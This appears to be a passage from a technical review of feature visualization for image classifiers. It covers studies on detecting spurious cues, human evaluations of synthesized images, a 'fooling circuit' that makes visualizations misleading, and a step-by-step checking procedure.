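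In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether explanations can alert someone to a cue they don't already suspect. They tested four kinds of heatmap, the concept method TCAV, and influence functions, which rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction. They did not test activation maximization or any other method that synthesizes images.

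They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and tied one of three artificial cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to a single class. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they took images without the cue that the network did not assign to the chosen class, added the cue, and measured how often the prediction changed to that class, which they called the spurious score. They counted a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

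When the experimenter knew about the cue and chose images that contained it, the heatmaps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur. When the cue was unknown, none of the methods reliably revealed that the network used it. The heatmaps also gave false positives, partly highlighting the tag for normal networks that ignored it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network that relied on a spurious cue, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. People who saw explanations but were not warned about possible cues gave a median of 3, whichever method they used. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV users but stayed at 3 for users of heatmaps and influence functions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022)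 uses a score designed to compare all types of explanation and concludes, more favourably, that some may be effective for unknown cues.

The negative result does not automatically apply to class visualizations, because a heatmap can highlight a hospital tag only if the photograph contains one, whereas activation maximization could draw a tag without any photograph. But the viewer must still recognize the tag and find it suspicious. A blurred background would be hard to notice in an image that is already blurry, which may also partly explain why nobody found the style triggers.

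### Whether people can predict a unit's response

Other studies test whether synthesized images help people predict what will activate a unit. Borowski and colleagues reported in 2020 that, for hidden units, photographs from a dataset helped people more than synthesized images did. Zimmermann and colleagues introduced a different task in 2021, also for hidden units. Participants see images made for a unit and then two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and choose the copy that activates the unit more.

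Fel and colleagues applied this task to the output layer, using 19 ImageNet classes, three networks and 174 participants. The images maximized class logits, using either their own method, MACO, or the older frequency-based method, which has a weaker prior. A control group saw no images. MACO raised the odds of a correct answer to about 2.5 times those of the control group, or 2 times when a mask hid the parts of the image that mattered least. With the older method, the odds were about 1.3 times those of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

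In a pilot for this study, participants who saw no visualizations still chose correctly in 83 percent of trials. One of the two squares often fell on the background, and participants presumably assumed that the class object mattered more. Fel and colleagues then moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same one. This made the test harder, but it also removed most of the trials that could have shown whether people learn about the background from a visualization.

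Görgün and colleagues used a similar task to evaluate VITAL, with 42 participants and units from ResNet-50. The table gives the share of correct answers, with average confidence (maximum 3) in brackets.

| Method | Four output classes | Nine hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% (2.81) | 95.2% (2.43) |
| DeepInversion | 100% (2.62) | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% (2.51) | 88.9% (2.14) |
| Older frequency method | 90.5% (2.45) | 87.3% (2.05) |

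The percentages for classes are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would mean that people using MACO made three mistakes and people using VITAL made none. Görgün and colleagues give no result for people without visualizations, and the 83 percent in the earlier pilot suggests that they might have done quite well too. The hidden units are harder to guess, and VITAL's lead on them is about the same size.

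In the main study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images for hidden units matched the photographs that activate them, and described class images in their own words. The researchers consider the description task the most realistic because participants get no hint from the class name. They scored each description by its similarity to the true name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods', and its weaker images scored near 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods.

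This is good evidence that people recognize VITAL's class images. Like the pathologists' labels, it is only weak evidence of which cues the classifier uses, because the right answer was always the name of the class. Fel and colleagues warn that an image may have to differ statistically from natural photographs to show a spurious feature, and would then score worse on their measures.

### Images that the network treats differently from photographs

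All these studies test whether people learn something about a network from synthesized images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) shows that such an image can be completely unrelated to how the network processes photographs.

They built a "fooling circuit" into InceptionV1. Suppose F is the logit for "feather" and D is the logit for "donut". A small added classifier, E, gives 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesized images. The circuit replaces the feather logit with

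A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number and ReLU turns negative values into zero. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A follows the feather logit. For a synthesized image, the second term is zero and A follows the donut logit. Activation maximization starts from noise, so E stays at 0 throughout the run, and the visualization for "feather" shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every class and shifted all the visualizations by 100 places in the class list. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

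A log-probability target would not help here. Adding the same function to every logit leaves log-probabilities unchanged, but the fooling circuit changes each logit separately, so it also changes the probabilities of synthesized images. Maximizing the feather log-probability would presumably produce a donut too.

Another manipulation needs no classifier. Synthesized images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added terms that stay at zero until the excitation exceeds anything seen on natural images. In a hidden layer of ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly identical, and accuracy did not change at all. (The premise doesn't always hold. Görgün and colleagues found that MACO and the older method activated 90 hidden units of ResNet-50 less, on average, than each unit's 50 strongest photographs.)

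Geirhos and colleagues think such sabotage may rarely be plausible, and they use it mainly to motivate a test of ordinary networks. For each layer, they compare how similarly the network processes two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a visualization paired with photographs of its class. A good cat visualization should activate much the same units as cat photographs. They find that ordinary networks process visualizations largely along different paths from photographs, and conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They also prove that visualizations can be guaranteed reliable only when a lot is already known about the network.

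The best reply is that similarity to photographs is the wrong standard for some purposes. Casper and colleagues concede in their benchmark paper that synthesized features are not real inputs, but argue that this helps find failures that the available data don't contain. A visualization of "bullfrog" that showed the planted smiley emoji would do badly on the test of Geirhos and colleagues, because it would activate few of the units that photographs of frogs activate, but it would correctly show a cue the network uses.

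The reply works for someone who searches for unknown cues and then checks them, but it doesn't justify the claim that a visualization shows how the network normally recognizes frogs. Geirhos and colleagues themselves write that visualizations are a useful tool, and they hope for more reliable ones. Prototype Generation is one attempt, using weak priors to get images with more natural activations inside the network. VITAL goes further and copies the activations of real photographs, but a cue absent from its reference photographs is then unlikely to appear.

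### A checking procedure

The following steps use a class visualization to gather evidence about a suspected cue. They can't reveal a cue that appears in none of the images, and every method failed on the style triggers, which suggests that some cues will stay hidden.

1. Record the target's logit, its probability and the highest rival logits for every synthesized image, and compare the logit with its range on real photographs of the class. This prevents the conclusion that an image shows what the network recognizes as the class when the network recognizes something else. For example, Görgün and colleagues made a MACO image for "Maltese dog" that ResNet-50 labelled "silky terrier" with probability 0.41 and "coral reef" with 0.20. A logit far above that of any photograph is also a warning, because the network may behave differently there.

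2. Make the images with both a logit target and a log-probability target, from the same starting images, with the same prior and with the class gradient rescaled to a fixed length. An object that appears only with the logit may be a cue shared by several classes, or the result of a function added to every logit, and it would be wrong to conclude that it sets this class apart. An object missing only from the log-probability images may still count in favour of the class, so it would be wrong to conclude that the network ignores it.

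3. Repeat the runs with several random starts and at least two different priors, and also run any generator without the class term. This guards against taking an accident of the starting noise, or something the generator tends to draw anyway, for a cue. It also guards against concluding too quickly that a cue is absent, since the same logit target did well with one representation of the image and badly with another in the trojan benchmark.

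4. Find real photographs of the object with the cue, the object without it, and the cue without the object, and record the same numbers for each. These photographs help to separate a cue that the network uses from one that it needs, which a visualization can't do. They also expose a fooling circuit, because an actual donut would not raise the feather logit, and they catch a detector that serves several purposes, such as the one for baseball stitching and shark teeth.

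5. Add the cue to photographs that lack it, remove it from photographs that have it, and measure the change. Photographs with and without a feeder may also differ in lighting or framing, and this step prevents the conclusion that the feeder caused a difference that came from something else. A control patch of the same size, with unrelated content, shows whether the edit worked only by covering part of the object. The target's lead over its strongest rival should be recorded as well as the label, because a cue can matter without changing the answer. In a large test of SNAFUE between similar classes, only 6.9 percent of the selected natural patches changed the label to the target class in at least half of the photographs.

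In an invented example, step 5 tests whether a classifier relies on glass bowls to recognize goldfish. The network initially labels none of 100 photographs of other things "goldfish". Pasting in an empty bowl changes 30 of them to "goldfish", while pasting in a vase of the same size as a control changes 2, so the spurious score is 0.30 for the bowl and 0.02 for the vase. The network also recognizes 94 of 100 goldfish in bowls, and still recognizes 90 after an editor replaces each bowl with a pond. The classifier therefore uses bowls as a cue for goldfish, but can usually recognize goldfish without them.
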